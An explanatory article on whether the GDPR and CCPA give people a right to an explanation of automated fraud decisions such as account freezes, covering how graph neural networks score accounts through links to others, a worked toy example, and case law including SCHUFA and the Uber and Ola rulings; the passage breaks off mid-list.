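# The right to an explanation of automated fraud decisions under the GDPR and the CCPA, and the limits of explaining graph models

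## How graph models make fraud decisions, and why people ask for reasons

Banks, payment companies, online marketplaces and delivery platforms use software to estimate which of their customers are committing fraud. Many use the estimates to make fraud decisions: they decline a payment, freeze or close an account, refuse an application, or remove a seller or driver from the platform. Two privacy laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), require firms to explain some automated decisions to the people affected. This is especially hard when a model scores a person partly by their links to others, because part of the reason for the decision is then in other people's records.

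In a fictional example, a woman tries to pay her rent and finds that her bank has frozen her account. The bank's message mentions a security check and gives no other reason. Her account had a fraud score of 0.679 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank freezes every account that scores above 0.5.

To contest the freeze, she would need to know that a model produced the score, whether any employee reviewed it, and whether it came from something she did or from somebody she has a link to. If the cause was a large incoming transfer, she can send the bank an invoice. An invoice won't help if the cause was a phone she once shared with a person the bank regards as a fraudster. In that case she would need to know which phone it was, when they shared it, and why the bank believes the other person committed fraud. She would need these details before she could reply that she bought the phone second-hand,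 or that the bank is wrong about the other person.

Real customers report the same trouble. *Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes two Revolut users who struggled to get answers after the bank froze their accounts. In *Frozen or stolen?* (2026), Place reports that the owner of a precious-metals business in San Diego is suing Bank of America over about $50,000 that has sat in a frozen account for 18 months. A freeze can start with a model, a fixed rule or an employee's suspicion, and a customer who gets no reasons cannot tell which.

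Some of these decisions are wrong. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer organisation Which?, reports that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received at least 1,389 new complaints about closed current accounts in 2022-23 and upheld a quarter of them. These figures cover only people who felt wronged enough to complain, so they don't give a general error rate. The damage is often lasting, because the bank very rarely reopens the account even after the customer wins.

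A British bank can go further and record a marker on the National Fraud Database, which the industry body Cifas runs for hundreds of banks, lenders, insurers and telecoms firms. The marker lasts up to six years, and the bank does not have to tell the customer about it. The ombudsman upheld 31% of complaints that involved Cifas; Cifas replied that reversals are extremely few beside the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022. In one case that Lipson describes, the ombudsman accepted that a bank had grounds to close a woman's account, but ordered it to remove the marker because it had not shown she was complicit in fraud. A customer can argue that she had contact with fraud but took no part in it only if she knows which of the two the bank relied on.

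US regulators let banks explain why they closed an account, as long as the banks do not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the government about possible crime. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should require this explanation.

### From a table of customers to a graph

Many fraud models work from a table in which each row is a customer, a payment or a login, and each column is a feature such as the age of the account, the amount of the payment or the number of transfers in the past week. A common choice is gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost is the best-known software for building one. The model scores every row separately, so it treats two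 accounts that log in from the same phone on the same night as unrelated unless someone has added a column that records the overlap.

This is a weakness because fraud is often organised. In *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues (2025) studied fraud at the US bank Capital One in which criminals break into customers' accounts and move money out. The bank's XGBoost model scored each online session in isolation, so evidence of fraud in one session could not raise the score of another on the same device. Money laundering poses a similar problem. Criminals send money through the accounts of "mules", people who lend or sell the use of their accounts, in many small transfers that each look ordinary. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) locates the evidence in the counterparties and addresses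 that accounts in a mule network share, rather than in any single transfer.

Fraud teams therefore also store their data as a graph, a network of things (nodes) joined by links (edges). The nodes may be accounts, devices, cards or payees, and an edge may stand for a payment or a shared phone. At Curve, a British payments app, the nodes are users, and an edge joins two users who share an identifier such as a device, a funding card or contact details, according to Pereira and Zhang's *Scaling Network Analysis for Fraud Prevention with BigQuery Graph* (2026). The Capital One team made each online session a node and drew an edge from an earlier session to a later one if they shared an account, a device or an internet address.

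The choice of nodes and edges affects the explanation a person can later get. A shared internet address may connect strangers in the same café, while a shared bank card usually connects people who know each other. Both become edges, and the model can't treat them differently unless the team records the type of each edge.

### How a graph neural network scores an account

A graph neural network (GNN) scores a node from its own data and from data that its neighbours pass along the edges. Every node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. The model then works in rounds, usually called layers. In each round it averages the lists of a node's neighbours and combines that average with the node's own list. For a node v in round k, the version that Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used is, in simplified notation:

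mᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = average of hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ over the neighbours u of v

hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ( W⁽ᵏ⁾ [hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ ; mᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾] + b⁽ᵏ⁾ )

Here h is a node's list of numbers, m is the average of its neighbours' lists, and the semicolon joins the two lists end to end. W is a grid of weights and b is a set of constants, both of which the developers fit to past cases with known outcomes. σ is a simple curve that lets the model represent more than straight-line relationships. After the last round, a final formula turns the node's list into a score between 0 and 1. Other GNNs follow the same pattern but replace the plain average with a sum or a weighted average.

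Each round carries information across one edge, or hop, so two rounds carry it across two. Suppose that X shares a phone with Y, Y shares a card with Z, and X and Z have nothing in common. Z starts with the value 1, for confirmed fraud, and X and Y start with 0. In each round, every node moves to the halfway point between its own value and the average of its neighbours' values. After the first round, Y is at 0.25, because its neighbours average 0.5, and X is still at 0. After the second round, X is at 0.125, because part of Z's fraud record has reached it through Y.

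A node's neighbourhood is all the nodes within its reach, and nothing outside it can affect the score. Neighbourhoods grow fast. If every account has ten links, up to 100 other accounts lie within two hops. The Capital One team found that two or three rounds gave a good balance between accuracy and speed, and it limited growth by keeping only the most recent earlier sessions for each shared account, device or address. Its results improved as it extended the period covered by the links from one day to 120 days. A customer who wants to contest a score from such a model may therefore have to account for a device she last used four months ago.

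### A worked example

The frozen account of the fictional customer is account A. It shares devices with four other accounts, and the bank has already investigated all of them:

| Account | Link to A | Outcome of the bank's investigation | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | shared device | confirmed fraud | 1 |
| C | shared device | confirmed fraud | 1 |
| D | shared device | no fraud | 0 |
| E | shared device | no fraud | 0 |

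The model has a single round and uses only two quantities. The first, a, is A's own activity level on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.5. The second, m, is the average flag of A's neighbours. The formula is:

score = sigmoid(−2.5 + 0.5a + 6m)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it turns 0 into exactly 0.5. The bank freezes accounts that score above 0.5. For account A the calculation runs as follows:

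1. The average flag is m = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.
2. A's own activity contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. The neighbours contribute 6 × 0.5 = 3.
4. The total is −2.5 + 0.25 + 3 = 0.75.
5. The score is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁷⁵) = 1 / 1.472 = 0.679, and the bank freezes the account.

The accounts, weights and threshold are all invented, and the weights are deliberately lopsided. A cannot prevent the freeze by changing how she uses her own account. With no activity at all (a = 0) the score would be 0.622, and with the highest possible activity (a = 1) it would be 0.731. The freeze depends on the flags on B and C. If the bank had cleared either one, m would be 0.25 and the score 0.321, well below the threshold. A customer who responded to this freeze with payslips and receipts would be explaining her own activity, which had almost no part in the decision.

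Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used a feature much like the average flag. They gave their model the share of known frauds among the earlier sessions linked to the one it was scoring, counting only outcomes the bank would have known at that moment. The toy model differs from a real one mainly in size. It has only two weights and a constant, so anybody can work out why A's account froze. A real GNN has many thousands of weights, often spread over several rounds, and its operator usually needs a separate method to reconstruct the reasons for a decision.

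### Graph models in use

WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service, screens its users in two stages, according to *Grad* (2025). It first checks every user against its blacklists and fixed rules and blocks anyone who matches. For everyone else, it builds several networks from records of user activity and runs a graph model on them. *Grad* proposes a replacement for the graph model already in service. In an online test, the new model reached an AUC of 93.31%, against 77.99% and 80.30% for two models already running. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent case above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50%. To explain a decision, such a service would have to start by telling the user which stage flagged them, since a blacklist entry and a network score need different explanations.

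Outside finance, the Chinese delivery platform Meituan ran a GNN on live traffic for a week to find people who abuse discounts and cashback. *PromoGuardian* (2025) reports that the model exposed a large group whose organisers ran several accounts to get round a limit. The developers had no independent record of who was a fraudster that week, so they counted a detection as correct if the platform's existing manual rules also rated the user as risky. Their precision figures therefore measure agreement with those rules, and an honest user wrongly flagged by both the model and the rules would count as a correct detection.

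Other operators use the graph without the neural network. *GraphFAS* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Ant Group runs at Alipay, its payment service. The system calculates plain statistics about the accounts around a person, such as the share of known fraudsters two hops away, and adds them as columns to an ordinary table for a tree model. It handles millions of accounts a day. The developers chose this design partly because they judged that GNNs often fail the interpretability requirements of financial risk control, whereas an analyst can check a column with a plain name. However, a person's score still depends partly on other people. In one example from the paper, a person is not a debtor, but 20% of their direct contacts and all of their contacts at two hops are, so the system treats that person as a higher risk. A reason such as "all of your contacts' contacts are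 debtors" is easy to understand, but the person can do very little about it.

Curve also relies on graph searches and rules. Pereira and Zhang estimate that the automated blocks these trigger saved the company about $12 million in 2025, and that the searches identify fraudulent users with roughly 72% accuracy. They appear to use that figure to mean the share of flagged users who were fraudsters. If so, more than a quarter of flagged users were not. Curve's staff also review cases by hand.

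The more a GNN outperforms a simpler model, the better a firm's reason for using it even though it is harder to explain. At Capital One, the XGBoost model scored an AUC of 79.83% on five months of sessions that the developers had kept out of training. The GNN scored 82.27%, and 84.46% once the developers added the bank's existing fraud records for linked sessions, so nearly half of the total improvement came from those records. The test used historical data, and the score was meant to trigger extra identity checks, which burden an honest customer far less than a freeze does.

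The mule study used a dataset from the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an arm of India's central bank, with 400 million transactions and 94,063 labelled accounts, 2.6% of them confirmed mules. Tree models did better than the graph models over the first hundred alerts, but only the graph models stayed precise further down the list. On this evidence, a bank that acts automatically on thousands of alerts would have a strong reason to prefer graph models, but a bank whose investigators can handle a hundred would have little reason to.

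The largest gap comes from synthetic data. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani et al., 2026) compared models on about five million simulated transactions, of which 0.1% were money laundering. The best GNN scored 64.85% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards finding the rare illicit cases with few false alarms. XGBoost scored 38.46% with the same input features. The best GNN had additions that let information flow in both directions along a payment and updated the data on each edge. A GNN of similar size without these additions scored about 34%, below XGBoost. The simulation also inserts laundering schemes with distinctive shapes in the graph, which favours models that can represent those shapes.

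### The two laws

The GDPR has applied throughout the European Union since May 2018. It binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and protects data subjects, the people the data is about. It also applies to firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each member state has a data protection authority that investigates complaints and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. People can also take a controller to court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on how to interpret the regulation. The United Kingdom kept its own version, with its own regulator, after leaving the EU, and firms such as Curve must follow it when they deal with British customers.

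California's legislature passed the CCPA in 2018, it took effect in 2020, and voters strengthened it by ballot measure later that year. It applies to for-profit companies that operate in California and exceed certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million or buying or selling data on 100,000 or more residents or households. It protects consumers, defined as California residents. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce it. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches, so a Californian who receives no explanation of a fraud decision can complain to the agency but cannot sue the business under the CCPA. The agency also writes the detailed regulations, including those on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). Neither the CCPA nor the GDPR covers every fraud decision, and under both, much depends on how involved a human was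 in the outcome.

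## Which automated fraud decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fraud decision that fits this description is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies. Articles 13 to 15 also require the controller to give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. A person whose case falls outside Article 22(1) can still ask for a copy of their data, but has a much weaker claim to know how a model used it.

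The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The court held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which binds controllers even if the person never objects. It also confirmed that the prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

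### What counts as a decision, as automated and as significant

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The court relied on recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, which says that a decision "may include a measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. On this reading, a blocked payment, a frozen account and a rejected application are all decisions.

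"Automated processing" is also broad. It includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, behaviour or economic situation, but it doesn't require profiling or machine learning. A fixed rule that blocks everyone on a blacklist counts, as does a graph neural network.

Most disputes over Article 22 concern the word "solely". In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. If the reviewer weighs the case, Article 22 no longer applies. The controller then needs no exception and has no specific duty to explain the logic, even if the model's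 score prompted the review and the reviewer agreed with it.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status, such as the cancellation of a contract. What counts as "similarly significant" is less clear, but the sum involved can be small. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had already held that the credit agency owed her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment.

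### When a bought-in score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay. When she asked about her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

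The CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself count as a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU accepted that finding. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, and the bank might owe her one but could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

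The ruling therefore put SCHUFA's own scoring under the Article 22 prohibition. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must now comply.

The same reasoning fits fraud scores that a bank buys from a vendor. Suppose the bank of A, the fictional customer from the previous section, gets her score from a vendor that pools data from many banks. The vendor runs the graph model and sends the bank only the score, 0.679. The bank freezes her account because of it but can't tell her that the score came from the fraud flags on accounts B and C, because the vendor holds those flags. The CJEU was worried about this gap, and A should be able to demand the explanation from the vendor. She may first have to find out that the vendor exists, and she can do so by asking the bank under Article 15 where it got its data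 about her.

The CJEU was ruling on credit scores, so applying its ruling to fraud scores is an extension, though its reasoning doesn't depend on credit. It is harder to say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The CJEU set no percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for academic commentary on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU took its description of the banks' practice from the referring court. A bank that freezes accounts on the vendor's score alone clearly draws strongly on it. A bank that uses the score as one of fifty inputs to its own model probably does not, and in that case A's claim is against the bank. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how often the bank departs from the score, which A cannot check without seeing the bank's records.

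The vendor must also be a controller. SCHUFA was one because it decided for itself how to score people. A vendor that only runs software on a bank's instructions is a processor under the GDPR, and the bank keeps the duties.

### Human review at Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange brought them for members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal (Worker Info Exchange, *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU*, 2023).

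One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber sent each driver a message saying the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, the messages to drivers 1, 2 and 4 gave no details of what they had allegedly done wrong. Only driver 3 learned which behaviour had led to the deactivation.

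Uber argued that people, not software, had made these decisions. Its detection software, ERAF, used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of a risk team then examined each case, and internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's output. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", as De Clercq reports in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. EU Law Analysis (2021) notes that the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its review, which helps to explain the ruling because Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven.

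The appeal court reversed the result for drivers 1, 2 and 4. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, quotes the court's conclusion that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Driver 3 lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

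Uber said it followed the same procedure for all four drivers, but the outcomes differed because of what it could show about each case. A written policy requiring two employees to agree is therefore weak evidence on its own. A controller also needs a record of what the reviewers looked at and whether they could have decided otherwise. An interview is good evidence that a person was involved, but it does not prove that the interviewer understood why the software had flagged the driver.

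BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, using all the relevant data. This matters for graph models because their scores are hard to check without more information. An investigator at A's bank who sees just the score 0.679 can only accept or ignore it. If she also sees the four accounts that share devices with A and the outcome of each investigation, she can ask A how she knows B and C, and clear the account if the answer is convincing.

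The court held that Uber had wrongly refused to give drivers 1, 2 and 4 information about the automated decisions. Uber had argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets about its anti-fraud processes, but it had not shown that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. In the Ola case, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" that the company calculated for each of them. The court treated this calculation as an automated decision too, and Ola had to disclose information about the scores. The companies had two months to comply (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*).

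Uber did not comply in full, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Behavior that triggered a fraud suspension included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966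 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The authority found that no human took part in these deactivations, so it did not need to judge the quality of any review. The French regulator's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) explains that the effects were significant because blocked drivers could not take rides or earn money. Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. If the decision stands, it will confirm that a temporary measure can be a solely automated decision, whatever happens afterwards.

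### The exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

A payment company can argue that automated screening is necessary for its contract with the customer, because no workforce could check millions of payments by hand in real time. This argument is strong for an instant check but weaker for a three-week freeze, because an employee could have looked at the account on the first day. Data protection authorities have generally read "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception fails if a less intrusive method would work.

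The exception for decisions authorised by law can cover fraud detection, but the controller has to point to an actual law that contains suitable safeguards for the person. Under recital 71, a law may authorise automated decisions "for fraud and tax-evasion monitoring and prevention purposes" and to ensure the security and reliability of a service, but the recital does not itself authorise anything. The CJEU added in SCHUFA that the law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, such as data minimisation, and its rules on the lawful grounds for processing. National legislators cannot settle in advance how to balance a company's interests against the individual's.

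The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, is an example of a narrow authorisation. It lets banks use automated processes for their checks on customers, but requires meaningful human intervention before a bank refuses or ends a customer relationship. A bank that closed accounts with no human involved could therefore not rely on the authorisation. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where a suspicious activity report is concerned.

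Few firms could rely on the consent exception for fraud prevention. Consent must be freely given, and a customer who has to agree to automated fraud decisions to open a bank account has little choice. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so a fraudster could switch off the controls by withdrawing it.

If a firm relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If it relies on an authorising law, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include at least the same rights, along with measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. These rights take effect after the decision, so if an employee reviews A's freeze a week later at her request, the review is a safeguard but does not make the original freeze a human decision.

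Under Article 22(4), solely automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A payment to a clinic or a donation to a mosque can reveal such information. A graph model with edges based on payments may therefore use sensitive data even if no column in the bank's tables is labelled sensitive.

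### Four fraud decisions

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies differently to a declined card payment, a frozen account, a deactivated driver and an insurance claim that software sends to a person for review.

When a bank declines a card payment, software usually makes the decision within a fraction of a second, with no human involved. Whether Article 22 covers the refusal depends on its effect. A shopper who pays with another card has lost almost nothing, so most single refusals probably fall outside the rule. If the payment was a rent deposit due that evening, or if the bank refuses every payment for a week, the effect may well be significant. The bank can see the amount and the payee, but usually not what the customer stands to lose, so it cannot reliably tell in advance which refusals are covered.

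The freeze on account A is a much clearer case. It happened without human involvement, and A can no longer pay her rent. The bank's best argument is that the freeze is only a temporary hold until an investigator reviews it. Uber made a similar argument about its suspensions, and the Dutch authority fined it anyway. A hold that an investigator lifts after ten minutes would be different, because it would hardly affect the customer. If Article 22 covers the freeze, the contract exception may justify the first hours, since stolen money can leave an account in seconds. The exception becomes harder to rely on with each day that nobody reviews the case.

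Deactivation has significant effects on a driver who earns a living on the platform, and in the 2023 case it also had legal effects, because Uber ended the drivers' contracts. The remaining dispute is usually about the human review. Drivers have the strongest claim if software alone suspended them, while a driver who, like driver 3, had an interview before the decision will probably fail. Drivers whose cases an employee looked at without contacting them fall in between, and the Amsterdam ruling favours them if the platform cannot show what the employee contributed.

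The insurance claim is the hardest of the four cases for the person affected. Software marks the claim as suspicious, and an employee then decides whether to pay. If the employee investigates properly, Article 22 doesn't apply, even though the claim would have gone through without the flag. Article 22 could still apply if the claimant shows that the review is a formality, for example because the insurer rejects nearly every flagged claim without further enquiries. It could also apply if the flag does serious harm by itself, for example by automatically stopping a payment that a family needs after a house fire while the review takes months. Otherwise, Article 22 doesn't cover the insurer's reasons for sending the claim to review, although the flag may have come from the claimant's links to other people.

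### The position in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package that amends several EU digital laws at once. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may take them. It would also allow a firm to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. A bank could then defend a long automated freeze without showing that no employee could have looked at it.

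EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at EDRi, noted in *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* that the change would matter particularly to payment companies, which rely heavily on fraud analytics.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appears to have rejected the rewrite early in the negotiations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the structural changes to Article 22. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with the European Parliament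 come next. Until the two agree on a text, the original Article 22 remains in force, and the CJEU's reading of it as a prohibition still applies.

The CJEU ruled on automated decisions again in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which deals mainly with what a controller must tell the person affected and how to handle trade secrets. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information it owed.

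The United Kingdom has instead loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Firms may now generally make significant decisions by automated means if they apply safeguards, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and firms must consider how far the decision was based on profiling when they assess human involvement. The safeguards include telling people about such decisions and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

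A British bank can therefore freeze A's account automatically without needing an exception, as long as the model uses no sensitive data. It must still tell her about the decision and let her challenge it. A bank in Dublin or Berlin would first have to show that one of the three exceptions applied. This difference matters less to a customer who wants reasons, because both systems give her a right to information once a solely automated decision significantly affects her.

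### Why the AI Act adds little for bank customers

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help people who get no explanation of the logic through Article 22 of the GDPR because an employee properly reviewed their case.

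Article 86 of the EU AI Act will not help most people in fraud cases, because it covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes those used to detect financial fraud, so Article 86 does not help A, whose bank used a fraud model. It does not help the insurance customer with the flagged claim either, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

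Drivers are in a better position because the list also covers systems that firms use to monitor workers' behaviour or end work-related contracts, including those of self-employed people. A platform that relies on an AI system to deactivate drivers for fraud may therefore owe them an explanation under Article 86, even if a risk team makes the final decision. The platform would struggle to invoke the exclusion for fraud detection because that exclusion is in the entry on creditworthiness.

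Drivers may have to wait for this benefit. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators separated the changes to the Act from the rest of the Omnibus so that they could postpone the deadlines quickly, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains. The Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new fixed dates on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).

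## What explanation the GDPR requires

Three articles of the GDPR require a controller to inform people about its solely automated decisions. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data from somebody else, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks. All three use the same wording, which requires the controller to disclose that it makes such decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person.

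A bank must provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, so it usually includes this information in the privacy notice that customers see when they open an account. It normally has up to a month after obtaining the data to provide the Article 14 information. A customer can make an Article 15 request at any time, and the bank normally has a month to reply. Article 15 matters most to A, the fictional customer whose account a graph model froze, because she can use it after the freeze.

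The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, where the safeguards include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but are not binding on their own. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether someone like A could demand the reasons for her own freeze, or only a general description of the bank's system.

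### The dispute over individual decisions

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. The best-known rebuttal, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017), distinguishes explaining a system from explaining a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision (ex ante) from those given after it (ex post). A controller can explain the system before or after a decision, but can explain the decision itself only afterwards.

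A's bank could have explained its system in the privacy notice years before the freeze: "We score accounts by their activity and by the results of our fraud investigations into accounts that share a device with them. We freeze accounts that score above 0.5." Unlike the notice, an explanation of the decision would give her something specific to dispute: "Your account scored 0.679. Four accounts share a device with yours, and we found fraud on two of them. Your own activity made almost no difference."

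Wachter and colleagues accepted that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the system, which they called a "right to be informed", but denied that it entitles anyone to an explanation of a specific decision. Later in 2017, Selbst and Powles contested nearly every step of this argument in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They located the right in Articles 13 to 15. In their view, information about the logic involved has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is probably not a technical expert. It must at least allow her to exercise her rights, for instance by judging whether she has a discrimination claim.

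Much of the disagreement concerned Article 22(3), whose list of safeguards does not include an explanation. Wachter and colleagues believed the legislators left explanations out on purpose. The European Parliament had wanted them in the binding article, the Council of the EU suggested a recital instead, and the final text followed the Council. Selbst and Powles agreed that Article 22 does not create the right by itself, but they found the drafting history inconclusive, since the legislators might have left explanations out because Articles 12 to 15 already dealt with them.

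The two sides also disagreed about timing. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that a controller owes the information under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, before it makes any decision, so the information can only concern the system. They argued that Article 15 uses identical words and must therefore have the same meaning, even if the person asks after the decision. They added that the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, which makes little sense for a past decision. Selbst and Powles replied that this limit follows from the timing of Articles 13 and 14, which Article 15 does not share.

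Wachter and colleagues also relied on the history of the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The directive had already given people access to the logic of automated processing, and most member states had limited this to the general workings of a system. Selbst and Powles objected that the detailed evidence came from only two countries, Germany and Austria, and that the GDPR had added the word "meaningful" and a right to contest decisions, neither of which was in the directive. Selbst and Powles acknowledged that a draft of the data protection authorities' guidelines gave Wachter and colleagues some support, because it described Article 15 as a form of general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision".

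Selbst and Powles's most technical objection was that explaining the system cannot be separated from explaining the decision. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so anyone who has a complete explanation of the model and knows the input can work out the decision. If the bank gave A the formula of the toy model, her activity level and her neighbours' average flag, she could calculate her score. An incomplete explanation might tell her very little. For example, if a bank published the average importance of each factor in its model, this would inform a typical customer but not an unusual one.

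This objection is weaker for graph models than for the models that Selbst and Powles had in mind. They assumed that the person already has the input data, or can get it from the controller under the same articles. A can get her own activity level that way, but the average flag comes from the bank's records on B, C, D and E. An explanation of the system, even one that included the formula, would therefore not tell her why her account froze.

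### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice considered what explanation the GDPR requires. A phone operator had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her, sent her a score indicating very good credit standing and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. This information could not explain the refusal, and it suggested that she would be accepted.

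In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation, or at least adequate reasons for not providing one. The ruling became final, but the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough. The company had added nothing since the ruling. CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine exactly what she should receive. The expert listed:

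- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
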